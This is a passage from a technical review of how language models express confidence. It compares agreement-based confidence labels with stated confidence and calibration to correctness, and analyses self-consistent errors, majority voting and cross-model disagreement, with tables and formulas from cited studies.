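In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) applied Faithful Uncertainty Tuning to two more models and tested them on ten tasks, including mathematics and science. They used a revised cMFG that depends less on how a model's agreement rates are distributed. Average cMFG rose from 0.60 to 0.66 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.54 to 0.67 for Qwen3-8B. Llama's accuracy stayed at 31%, but Qwen's fell from 55% to 38%. As a rival group, they may not have found the best settings for the method, but the Qwen result shows that training on a model's own answers doesn't always protect its accuracy.

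Their own method uses reinforcement learning. The model gives a confidence score for each sentence, and a program rewards scores that are close to the agreement rate among its samples. The samples come from the current model, so the target changes as the model does. This largely avoids out-of-date labels, which Yona and colleagues identify as a basic problem with fixed training sets.

The method also asks the model to predict how faithful its scores were. If a response has above-average faithfulness, the program multiplies the faithfulness part of its learning signal by

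1 + Z, where Z = 1 − (predicted faithfulness − actual faithfulness)²

So responses that are both faithful and accurately assessed have the most influence. The average score reached 0.84 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen, compared with 0.77 and 0.51 without this multiplier. On PopQA, the trained models did about equally well at all levels of agreement, which a model that always stated 50% could not do. But the reward also includes terms for correctness and for calibration against correctness, so the method needs an answer key, which Faithful Uncertainty Tuning does not.

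Greater capability alone doesn't make large models faithful. With a prompt designed to improve faithfulness, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and GPT-5 0.61 in the same tests, all below the two trained 8B models.

In untrained models, the agreement rate that goes with a hedge such as "perhaps" varies between datasets, so users can't learn to read the word as, say, 80%. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, calculated the average agreement rate for each hedge, using 13 models and 11 datasets, and used it to predict agreement on new questions. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on questions from other datasets. Many models ranked their hedges in a similar order across datasets, but much of this similarity came from the difference between hedging and not hedging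 at all. When the researchers left out unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. Training therefore needs to give each hedge a fixed meaning.

A model could also get good scores without detecting anything about its own state. Yona and colleagues warn that it might learn to hedge whenever a question mentions someone obscure. This would often work, since models tend to disagree with themselves about obscure people, but it would fail when the model knows the fact well. A useful test would compare two models with different knowledge on the same questions. If each has learned to report its own agreement rate, its stated confidence should match the agreement among its own samples better than the agreement among the other model's samples.

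### What stated confidence should tell the user

Researchers disagree about whether the agreement rate is the right thing to report even when a model can report it accurately. Eikema and colleagues hold that stated confidence should convey the model's own belief, and that pretraining, search tools and other methods should be used to make those beliefs true. They think training confidence to match correctness would add new knowledge about the task and might discard the model's original beliefs.

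Yona and colleagues gave two arguments for this view in 2024. The first is that calibration to the truth is too demanding a goal. If a model can't tell which of its answers are right, it can only be calibrated by hedging them all equally, which helps nobody. But its agreement rate is always available in principle and can differ from answer to answer.

The second argument is a thought experiment about a model that learned from conspiracy channels and is now very confident of a false claim. To be calibrated, the model would have to say something like "I think so, but I'm really not sure". That would misrepresent its internal state, so the calibrated answer would be less honest than the confident one.

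The 2026 paper by Yona and colleagues also argues that hedging is more useful than withholding answers. It simulates a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71, a fairly typical value for factual questions. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, this model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct ones. Hedging lets it keep those answers and warn the reader about the doubtful ones. On this view, a confident statement means that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and a confident error is an honest mistake that only better knowledge can fix.

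One argument for reporting the chance of being right is that readers already interpret stated confidence that way. A person who reads "It is certain that the capital is Yangon" will take it as a claim about Myanmar, not about what the model would say next time. The faithfulness score also defines decisiveness as the reader's probability that the claim is true. Yet a model that gives the same wrong answer every time and calls it certain gets a perfect score, even though it leads the reader to believe something false. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't prevent this.

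The argument from usefulness also relies on calibration. In an example from Yona and colleagues, a hedge at 60% confidence is helpful because 60% of such answers are correct if the confidence is well calibrated. GPT-4.1 was badly calibrated on the difficult science questions in Ding's study, so a faithful report of its agreement would have misled anyone deciding whether to check an answer.

A calibrated model can still express more confidence in some answers than in others if it has some information about which ones are right. An AUROC of 0.71 is far from perfect, but it is enough to justify these differences.

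The thought experiment is harder to answer, because the model would be stating less confidence than its samples show. But a speaker can hold a view firmly and also know that such views have often been wrong. A doctor who feels sure of a diagnosis, but has been wrong about half of the similar cases, should tell the patient about that record, and it isn't dishonest to do so. The conspiracy-trained model would be in the same position if training had taught it how often its confident claims in that area were false.

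Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on making language models more consistent, treat calibration as a kind of self-description in which the model describes how often its sampled answers to a question are correct (its sampled accuracy). They point out that the model can't calculate this number by itself, because someone has to supply the correct answers. Ni and colleagues likewise define honest confidence as the chance of a correct response, and use agreement among sampled answers as a first approximation that takes little compute.

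In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models and found that existing methods for calibrating confidence to correctness could make hedging less faithful. They regard some trade-off between calibration and faithfulness as unavoidable, and say the choice depends on the application.

It is also unclear whether a model has a single belief to report. The agreement rate changes with temperature, even though the weights stay the same. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 study of models that reason at length, applied several ways of estimating confidence to the same reasoning and got different results for how faithful it was. If the estimates disagree, treating the agreement rate as the model's real belief is partly a convention.

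For someone deciding whether to rely on an answer, the chance that it is true is a better target than the agreement rate, and agreement is a good label only as far as it predicts that chance. The agreement rate is still useful to developers, because a low rate is a sign that a majority vote or a web search might change the answer. A system could report both numbers if it labeled them clearly.

### Whether agreement is the better signal

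If agreement is a proxy for truth, it should at least predict correctness better than the confidence the model already states. It did so on average for Qwen2.5-7B. But on 2WikiMultihopQA and ParaRel, which together have more than 15,000 test questions, the model's stated confidence predicted correctness better than agreement among 20 samples.

Newer models may have even less to learn from agreement. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi et al., 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 100 TriviaQA questions in September 2026. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence, then judged the answer again in a second call. The model also answered the question from scratch in three more calls, and the agreement score was the share of these answers that matched the original.

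| AUROC for correctness | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Confidence from a second call | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three new samples | 0.765 | 0.790 |
| Average of stated confidence and agreement | 0.973 | 0.926 |

Agreement was clearly the weakest signal for both models. Averaging it with stated confidence helped one model and hurt the other, and both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

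The study is very small, however. Meyer and colleagues dropped one disputed question and corrected several marking errors, which left 99 questions per model. DeepSeek got nine wrong and Claude got eight, so each wrong answer accounts for more than a tenth of a model's AUROC.

Four of DeepSeek's nine errors matched all three new samples. These errors have the highest possible agreement score, so they can at best tie with correct answers, and AUROC counts a tie as half. The AUROC for agreement therefore could not have exceeded (5 + 4 × 0.5) / 9, or 0.78. The actual 0.765 is almost at this limit, so DeepSeek's poor result comes almost entirely from these four questions. For Claude, with two such errors out of eight, the limit was 0.875.

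Three samples are also too few to show how consistently a model gives an answer. If it gives a wrong answer 80% of the time, three new samples will all repeat it 51% of the time, but twenty will do so about 1% of the time. Some of the unanimous errors might not have been unanimous with more samples. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, raising the number of samples from two to twenty increased the AUROC of agreement from 0.830 to 0.902. A similar gain would narrow the gap for DeepSeek and Claude but not close it.

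The matching rule may have put agreement at a further disadvantage. It compared normalized strings, and the manual check found seven correct answers that it had marked wrong, such as "Hazell" for "James Hazell". The same mismatch between samples would lower the agreement score of correct answers. A judge that compared meanings would probably have done better.

When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers in different but equivalent words, the model's stated confidence changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. This moved between 4% and 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8, which matters if software uses the threshold to decide which answers to check.

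These results make it unsafe to assume that agreement is a better signal than the model's stated confidence, though they don't show that it is generally worse. Training on agreement labels could greatly improve the estimates of a small model that gives 95% confidence for almost every answer. But if a model's stated confidence already separates right answers from wrong ones well, the same training could replace a good signal with a worse one. A developer can check this beforehand by comparing agreement and stated confidence on a few hundred questions with known answers.

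## When the model is consistently wrong

Checking agreement labels against known answers can have four results, because agreement can be high or low and the modal answer right or wrong. The table shows all four for a developer who draws ten samples per question and labels the modal answer, using nine matching samples as an example of high agreement and three as an example of low agreement. The last column gives the squared difference between the label and the outcome, which is the amount the label adds to a Brier score before averaging.

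| Agreement | Modal answer | Label | Sampled accuracy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Right | 90% | 90% | 0.01 |
| High | Wrong | 90% | 0% to 10% | 0.81 |
| Low | Right | 30% | 30% | 0.49 |
| Low | Wrong | 30% | 0% to 30% | 0.09 |

A 90% label on a wrong answer is further from the truth than a 30% label on a right one. It also takes away the reader's reason to check the answer, while the overly cautious 30% label usually just leads to an unnecessary check.

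If a model gives the same wrong answer in nearly every sample, that answer gets a confidence label near 100%. Training on this example teaches the model to be nearly certain of something false. It also makes the model more likely to give the false answer, unless the developer masks the answer so that it doesn't count toward the training loss.

### Why more questions or samples don't help

A large training set averages out sampling noise, but it doesn't correct the high confidence labels given to consistently wrong answers, because the labels are computed from agreement alone, without checking whether the answers are true.

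Let a be the agreement label for a question, and let y be 1 if the labelled answer is true and 0 if it is false. Take a group of questions that look alike to the model, so that it gives them all the same confidence c. If E[a] is the average label in the group, the expected squared error is

expected loss = (c − E[a])² + variance of a

As with the noisy labels earlier, this is smallest when c equals the average label, E[a]. The outcome y doesn't appear in the formula at all. More samples per question make each label less noisy, and more questions bring the model closer to E[a], but the model's overconfidence is E[a] − E[y], and neither change removes it. (More samples do reduce the upward bias of the modal share, which is a separate problem.)

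Suppose the group contains 100 questions:

| Questions | What the samples look like | Label | Modal answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | All give the right answer | 100% | 70 |
| 20 | All give the same wrong answer | 100% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% give the modal answer | 40% | 4 |
| All 100 | | 94% on average | 74 |

A model trained on these labels will state 94% confidence and be right 74% of the time. It would still state 94% if it were trained on 10,000 questions in the same proportions. With 1,000 samples per question, 90 of the labels would still be 100%. The average squared error between stated confidence and actual correctness is 0.232 at a confidence of 94% and 0.192 at 74%. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the 20-point gap between confidence and accuracy.

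A network that can tell the questions apart has the same problem. If it recognizes the ten doubtful questions, it will state 40% for those and 100% for the other 90, though only 70 of those 90 answers (78%) are right. Even if its activations contain some sign of which 20 are wrong, training pushes the network to ignore it, because all 90 have the same label and any difference in confidence among them would increase the loss. A loss on text has the same defect, since the target number still comes from a.

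The results of Ni and colleagues fit this argument. On 2WikiMultihopQA and ParaRel, where their agreement-trained head did worse than asking the untrained model, using more samples per label made little difference. Going from two samples to twenty changed the head's AUROC from 0.525 to 0.544 on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 0.636 to 0.621 on ParaRel.

### Why wrong answers usually scatter

Agreement labels are useful because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. A model that knows the year of a battle gives it in most samples, while one that is guessing gives several plausible years, so its samples agree less often. If its wrong guesses are spread evenly over M answers, two of them will match with probability 1/M, which is 1 in 100 for the years of a century and 1 in 3 for a question with three wrong options.

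Real guesses are less even than this. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured the chance that two wrong samples coincide. For a problem with n wrong samples, of which n(a) give the wrong answer a,

collision index = Σ n(a) × (n(a) − 1) / (n × (n − 1)), where the sum runs over the wrong answers

If six samples are wrong, and four give one answer while two give another, the index is (12 + 2) / 30, or 0.47. Althoubi drew eight samples per problem at a temperature of 0.6 from two sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model that can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning. Both modes use the same weights, so any difference between their results comes from the reasoning.

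| Question set | Answer format | 8B, no reasoning | 8B, reasoning | 32B, no reasoning | 32B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Open | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | Open | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| MATH-500 | Open | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| MMLU-Pro | Ten options | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| GPQA Diamond | Four options | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

Wrong answers coincide much more often on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended ones, but the small number of options is only part of the reason. If the models guessed evenly among the wrong options, the index would be 0.33 with four options and 0.11 with ten, yet the two multiple-choice sets have about the same index. The models must strongly prefer particular wrong options. The open-ended sets are also all mathematics, so some of the difference could be due to subject rather than format.

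Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons. This could be because a reasoning model makes fewer errors and the remaining ones come from different problems, so Althoubi repeated the analysis using only problems on which both modes had at least two wrong samples. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems. Reasoning also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. A reasoning model should therefore produce fewer bad labels overall, but when it gets a problem wrong, its samples are more likely to agree.

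### What makes a model repeat an error

A batch of samples could agree on a wrong answer by chance or because the model has a stable preference for it. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the agreement such a preference explains. For each question, they used other batches to estimate the model's preferences among wrong answers, simulated independent samples with those preferences, and compared the simulated agreement with the real one.

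For five open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 series, the simulation reproduced nearly all of it. For GPT-4.1, using Ding's data, it reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. The prompts for the GPT-4.1 runs were written separately, so the remainder may reflect differences between prompts rather than something about the model. A new batch of samples would therefore usually repeat the error. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate where the preferences come from.

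Experiments support bias in the training data as one source of consistent errors. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) generated profiles of 20,000 imaginary people and trained small language models on some of them. They controlled how often a person's surname determined facts such as birth city, much as a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. They then tested whether token probabilities, entropy and classifiers reading the network's activations could detect wrong answers. Some of these methods worked well when surnames carried no information, but most failed when a surname determined the fact 90% of the time. Only the strength of the correlation changed, so the correlation caused the failure. When asked about a person it has never seen, a model can confidently give the city that goes with the surname.

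Those detectors don't use repeated samples, so the experiment shows confident errors rather than repeated ones. Wang and colleagues looked at how consistently existing models, including GPT-5, repeat their answers on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Agreement over ten runs was higher when the names in the question and the model's answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. This is only a correlation, and names that often appear together may also belong to well-documented facts that the model gets right.

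The order of the options also affects agreement. Ding drew 50 samples for each of 48 GPQA Diamond questions, then did the same with the options in two other random orders. The majority answer, compared by content rather than letter, stayed the same across all three orders on only 56% of the questions for GPT-4.1 and 35% for GPT-4.1-mini. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. A developer who labels multiple-choice questions should shuffle the options before every sample, so that a preference for a letter shows up as disagreement.

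The evidence on common misconceptions is weaker. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy, the entropy of the answer clusters, on these questions. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.58, while classifiers based on the model's activations reached 0.77 to 0.92. This result is consistent with models repeating misconceptions from their training text, but the test used five samples per question and didn't vary the training text.

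Other explanations remain conjecture. A model may misread a question the same way every time. Asked "How many months have 28 days?", it might always answer "one", although every month has at least 28. New samples wouldn't correct this, but rewording the question might. Ding suggests that training on human preferences may concentrate a model's answers without making them more accurate, but says the study doesn't identify the cause. Tan and colleagues mention misconceptions and supervised training as possible causes, and call for controlled experiments.

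### How often it happens and whether it can be detected

Tan and colleagues made the most detailed study of repeated errors. They tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four Llama 3 models, with 1 to 70 billion, on questions from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. They compared each wrong greedy answer with 15 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 matched it and inconsistent otherwise. Llama-3.1-70B judged which answers were wrong, and a manual review of 300 judgements found one mistake.

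Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Large models don't necessarily keep the false beliefs of small ones. For example, if a small model gives a wrong answer in 80% of its samples and a larger model gives it in 99%, the error moves from the inconsistent group to the self-consistent group, where it can replace one that the larger model has corrected. Althoubi dropped a similar measure, the rate of unanimously wrong problems, because it depends on how much room a model has left to improve. Whether or not the false beliefs are the same, the trend is bad for labelling because a growing share of the model's errors will have labels of 100%.

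They then tested four kinds of error detector on Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. One test measured how well each detector separated right answers from self-consistent errors, and a second test used the same number of inconsistent errors instead. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models and two question sets.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
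|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of ten samples | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Classifier on the model's activations | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

The poor result for semantic entropy was nearly inevitable. The selection rule admits only errors with unanimous samples, which have zero entropy. Suppose a fraction u of the right answers is unanimous too. Those tie with the errors, and AUROC counts a tie as half. Every other right answer looks less certain than every error. So

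AUROC = u × 0.5 + (1 − u) × 0 = u / 2

This can't exceed 0.5. Two of the eight results were slightly higher, which could happen if the ten samples for semantic entropy were a separate batch from the 15 that defined the errors. The same rule makes semantic entropy look better than it is on inconsistent errors, because it removes every unanimous error from that group. On an ordinary mix of errors, agreement performs between these extremes.

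The results from the other detectors are more informative, because those detectors don't use the samples that defined the groups. All of them did worse on self-consistent errors, so these errors are harder to spot, but the classifier still did far better than chance. The activations therefore contain some sign that a unanimous answer is wrong, and a label of 100% trains a model to ignore it.

Requiring unanimity also leaves out many errors that would get harmful labels. If the model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.9, all 15 samples will match it only about 21% of the time (0.9^15), so the study would usually class the answer as inconsistent, even though its agreement label would average 90%. The low temperature has the opposite effect, because fewer answers would be unanimous at a temperature of 1, the more common setting for labels.

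Strong agreement, where at least 80% of the samples give the same answer, is therefore a more useful threshold than unanimity. Ding found strong agreement in 77% of the GPT-4.1 results on GPQA Diamond, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. On 28% of the questions, everyone who ran GPT-4.1 got strong agreement on a wrong answer, even though their prompts differed.

Newer models show the same pattern in smaller tests. Ding gave 48 of the questions to three Claude models, with ten samples per question. Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The corresponding error rates were 43% for Haiku 4.5 and 20% for Sonnet 4.6, so the most consistent model was not the most reliable. Meyer and colleagues also found unanimous errors from DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 in their small TriviaQA test, described earlier.

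When small models answer hard questions, most labels may be bad. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that majority voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of GPQA Diamond problems for a small Qwen model and on 65.7% for a small Llama model. On most such problems, a wrong answer wins the vote and gets the modal label. Average accuracy still rose slightly for both models because voting helped a great deal on a few problems, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss that voting lowered accuracy on most problems.

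Consistency across different prompts may carry a similar risk. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured whether models apply a concept the same way across related prompts. In a medical case study, the more consistent models were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after controlling for benchmark scores.

Some apparent errors are faults in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" option. For six of those seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Ding likewise found that a minority of the GPQA questions seemed ambiguous or mislabelled. Counts of unanimous errors are therefore somewhat too high, and a developer should check the key before treating a unanimous answer as false.

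### Labels from a second model

If a model's own samples can't reveal an error, another model's answers might. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. They therefore had a second model read each answer and trained another classifier on its activations. The final score was a weighted average:

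error score = (1 − λ) × score from the original model + λ × score from the second model

They used validation data to choose the weight λ separately for each case. AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

Part of this gain probably comes from using a second model with more knowledge. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to SciQ, the original classifier had an AUROC of 0.825. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the AUROC was 0.869, and the best λ was 1, which gives the original model no weight. But a Llama model with 3 billion parameters also helped. Its classifier had an AUROC of 0.813 alone and 0.845 when combined with the original, so a second model that makes different errors can help even if it isn't better.

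These classifiers learned from answers already marked right or wrong. Without an answer key, a developer could ask the second model the same questions and label each of the first model's answers with the share of the second model's samples that match it. In the earlier example, 70 of the 90 unanimous answers were right and 20 were wrong. If the second model is also unanimous on these questions and matches 63 of the 70 right answers, the usefulness of the labels depends on how many of the 20 wrong answers it repeats.

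| New label | If it repeats 2 of the 20 errors | If it repeats 8 of the 20 errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63 right, 2 wrong (97% right) | 63 right, 8 wrong (89% right) |
| 0% | 7 right, 18 wrong (28% right) | 7 right, 12 wrong (37% right) |

Under the old labels, all 90 answers were labeled 100%, and 78% of them were right. The new labels are better in both columns because they train the model to treat the two groups differently. They also introduce a new kind of error, because seven right answers are now labeled 0% only because the second model didn't produce them. The label is also no longer the model's own agreement rate, so a model that learned it well would be less faithful in the sense used earlier.

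Two errors in 20 is close to the 9.6% overlap, but the overlap figure is probably too optimistic as a guide. It includes a shared error only if Llama repeated it in every sample, so a wrong answer that Llama gave 80% of the time would usually not count. Llama-3.1-70B is also five times the size of Qwen2.5-14B and may have known many of the answers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured overlap among multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where chance would give 33%, and 42% on the other, where chance would give 13%. These figures are compatible with the 9.6% because they exclude questions that either model got right. If a second model were wrong on a quarter of the questions the first got wrong, and gave the same wrong answer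 on 40% of those, the overlap would be 10% of the first model's errors. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, which is more worrying for labelling.

Two studies from 2026 found that different models often give the same wrong answer. On questions that both GPT-4.1 and a Claude model got wrong, Ding found that their majority answers matched in 10 of 15 cases for Haiku 4.5, 10 of 14 for Sonnet 4.6 and 6 of 12 for Opus 4.7, where 27% to 38% would be expected by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Confidence labels based on agreement among those models would have been high for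 many wrong answers.

Using several models gives less weight to any one model's gaps. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, drew two answers from each of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They define a model's total uncertainty as its disagreement with itself plus the extra disagreement between it and the group. The self-disagreement cancels out of this sum, which leaves

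total uncertainty = 1 − average similarity between the model's answers and the group's answers

The model is one of the five, so its consistency counts for a fifth of the average. With ten samples for each method, this score had a higher average AUROC than self-disagreement on all ten tasks. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA but small on TruthfulQA, where models may well share the same misconceptions. In a separate test on SimpleQA, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that the method can fail when the models have similar training data, and when a question has many valid answers, because disagreement is then weak evidence of error.

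Another version takes less compute because it needs no new answers. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) has a second model read the first model's answer once and measures how improbable the tokens are under that second model. On MMLU, this measure had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. It did worse than entropy for some model pairs and tasks. When Qwen2.5-7B checked a small Llama model's answers on a version of TriviaQA that supplied a passage, the AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.80 for the Llama model's own entropy. The measure also depends on how an answer is worded, and it isn't a probability, so it would have to be converted to one before it could serve as a confidence label.

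If the second model is much stronger, a developer could use its answers as an answer key and compute an approximate sampled accuracy. Kim and colleagues tested models as judges in this way and found that each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked an error as correct whenever it made the same error. Each judge also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own answers were wrong. Labels made this way for a weaker model would again be too high on average, and the developer would need some questions with known answers to measure by how much.

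## When the model is right but inconsistent

Agreement labels can also be too low. A model may give the right answer in only a few of its samples because its guesses vary, because it usually gives a wrong answer, or because the question has several right answers. As the four-case table showed, a low label on a right answer is a smaller error than a high label on a wrong one. But training on these low labels teaches the model to hedge on answers people could have used.

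### A right answer with many weak rivals

Suppose a model answers a mathematics problem correctly with probability 0.4 and gives each of six wrong answers with probability 0.1. Any single sample is more likely to be wrong than right. But the right answer is four times as likely as any one wrong answer, so it will almost always be the most common answer among many samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about a model that is right only 30% of the time but whose errors are diverse.

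The number of samples a majority vote needs depends heavily on how much more often the model gives the right answer than its most common wrong answer. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) calculate that if a question has only two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time, a majority vote needs 40 samples to be right 90% of the time. The table compares the two cases, with ties broken at random.

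| Samples in the vote | Right answer 40%, six rivals at 10% each | Right answer 60%, one rival at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 10 | 76% | 73% |
| 40 | 99% | 90% |

With 40 samples, the vote is more reliable in the first case than in the second, even though its agreement label is lower (about 40% against 60%). Lyu and colleagues proposed an alternative measure, the gap between the top two answers, which ranks the two cases correctly (0.3 against 0.2).

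Whether 40% is too low depends on which answer it describes. If the system shows the user one new sample, that answer will be right 40% of the time, so 40% is the correct confidence. If the system draws 40 samples and shows the most common answer, that answer will be right 99% of the time. Stating 40% confidence would then give a Brier score of about 0.36, compared with 0.01 for stating 99%.

Labelling each sample with its own answer's share gives a different result again. The right answer gets 40% and each wrong answer gets 10%, so the average label is

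0.4 × 0.4 + 6 × (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.22

These labels are too low on average even for single samples, 40% of which are right. They are still better than labelling every sample 40%, with a lower Brier score (0.15 against 0.24), because the right answer gets the highest label.

These calculations assume that the leading answer is right. A developer without an answer key sees only that one answer has 40% of the samples and six others have 10% each. If the leading answer is right on only 40% of the questions with this pattern, the 40% label is also correct for that answer, and a vote over more samples would make the result more stable but not more accurate. Agreement labels are underconfident for leading answers only if those answers are right at a higher rate than their share of the samples.

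### Evidence from reasoning tasks

The best evidence that this happens comes from Nakkiran and colleagues, who ran more than 650 evaluations on two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions. Pretrained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on GSM8K, the grade-school math set. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well below 100% of the 50 samples. They were also underconfident on a harder set, OpenMathInstruct. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct. No type of model was underconfident on the factual questions.

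The same pretrained models were well calibrated on mathematics when they had to answer immediately, so mathematics itself isn't the cause. Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration only when a model can predict the distribution of its own answers in advance, which is harder when it reasons first. To test this, they trained small sets of added weights to predict the distribution of final answers from the question. Models whose answers were easier to predict were better calibrated. The theory explains why calibration can fail but not why it fails in this direction. A likely reason is that arithmetic slips produce many different wrong answers, which together lower the right answer's share, though no single one becomes more common than the right answer.

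On harder problems, agreement tends to overstate accuracy instead. In all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark that Ding tested, average agreement was higher than the share of majority answers that were right. This held even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4.1-mini, prompted that way, averaged 61% agreement on AIME, but its majority answer was right 44% of the time. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, even the answers with the highest agreement were right only 52.5% of the time for the small Qwen model and 28.6% for the small Llama model. Steyvers and colleagues also found that agreement overstated accuracy, in data that included GSM8K, but they had removed many of the unanimous questions, so their result isn't directly comparable with Nakkiran and colleagues'.

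Widely scattered answers may also be less common in newer models. Althoubi found that turning on reasoning, without changing the model's weights, reduced the number of distinct answers to the MATH-500 problems from 522 to 339. The evidence for underconfidence on reasoning tasks is thin because it comes mainly from one study, and the evidence for instruction-tuned models covers only easy mathematics. A developer therefore shouldn't raise agreement labels without checking them against known answers.

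### When the right answer is in the minority

A vote can't help when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. On 164 (8%) of Cacioli's 2,000 trivia questions, the right answer appeared in the ten samples but did not win.

In the Myanmar example, training on the modal answer teaches the model to say "Yangon" with 60% confidence. The right answer, "Naypyidaw", never appears in the training data, so the model doesn't learn to give it or to attach any confidence to it.

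With an answer key, a developer can instead keep the right answer and label it with a confidence based on how often the model produced it, as *SaySelf* and *Uncertainty Distillation* do. The training example then pairs "Naypyidaw" with 10%. The answer part of the loss makes "Naypyidaw" more likely, so the label becomes too low, but the confidence part still trains the model to state 10%.

Keeping only right answers also makes the low labels inaccurate as a group. Suppose a model spreads its answers evenly over ten possibilities, one of them right, on each of 100 questions. If the developer keeps one example of every answer and labels each 10%, 100 of the 1,000 examples are right, so the label is accurate. If the developer keeps only the right answers, the remaining 100 examples are still labelled 10%, but all of them are right. Low labels for right answers therefore make sense only if the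 training data also include the wrong answers in their natural proportions, preferably with all the answers masked.

It is sometimes possible to find a right minority answer without a key. Taubenfeld and colleagues had the model rate each of its own solutions and used the ratings as weights in the vote:

weight(i) = exp(c(i) / T) / Σ exp(c(j) / T), where the sum runs over all the sampled solutions

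Here c(i) is the rating of solution i, and T controls how much the ratings matter. Suppose two solutions reach the right answer with weights of 0.3 each, and three reach the same wrong answer with a combined weight of 0.4. The right answer wins by 0.6 to 0.4, although it has fewer votes.

They tested this with nine open-weight models on four sets of reasoning problems. The best kind of rating was the probability the model gave to its solution being correct. With it, a weighted vote over ten samples was as accurate as an ordinary vote over an average of 18.6 samples. But when they compared a right and a wrong solution to the same question, the right one had the higher rating only 62.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random ratings. So when only a minority of samples give the right answer, weighting the votes will probably select it only some of the time.

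This ability to tell apart answers to the same question is separate from calibration. Taubenfeld and colleagues imagine a model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones, and that states 95% confidence in every answer to an easy question and 5% in every answer to a hard one. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing among several answers to one question. Training on modal answers alone could easily produce this kind of confidence.

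### Questions with several valid answers

Suppose a developer asks a model to name a river in France and draws ten answers:

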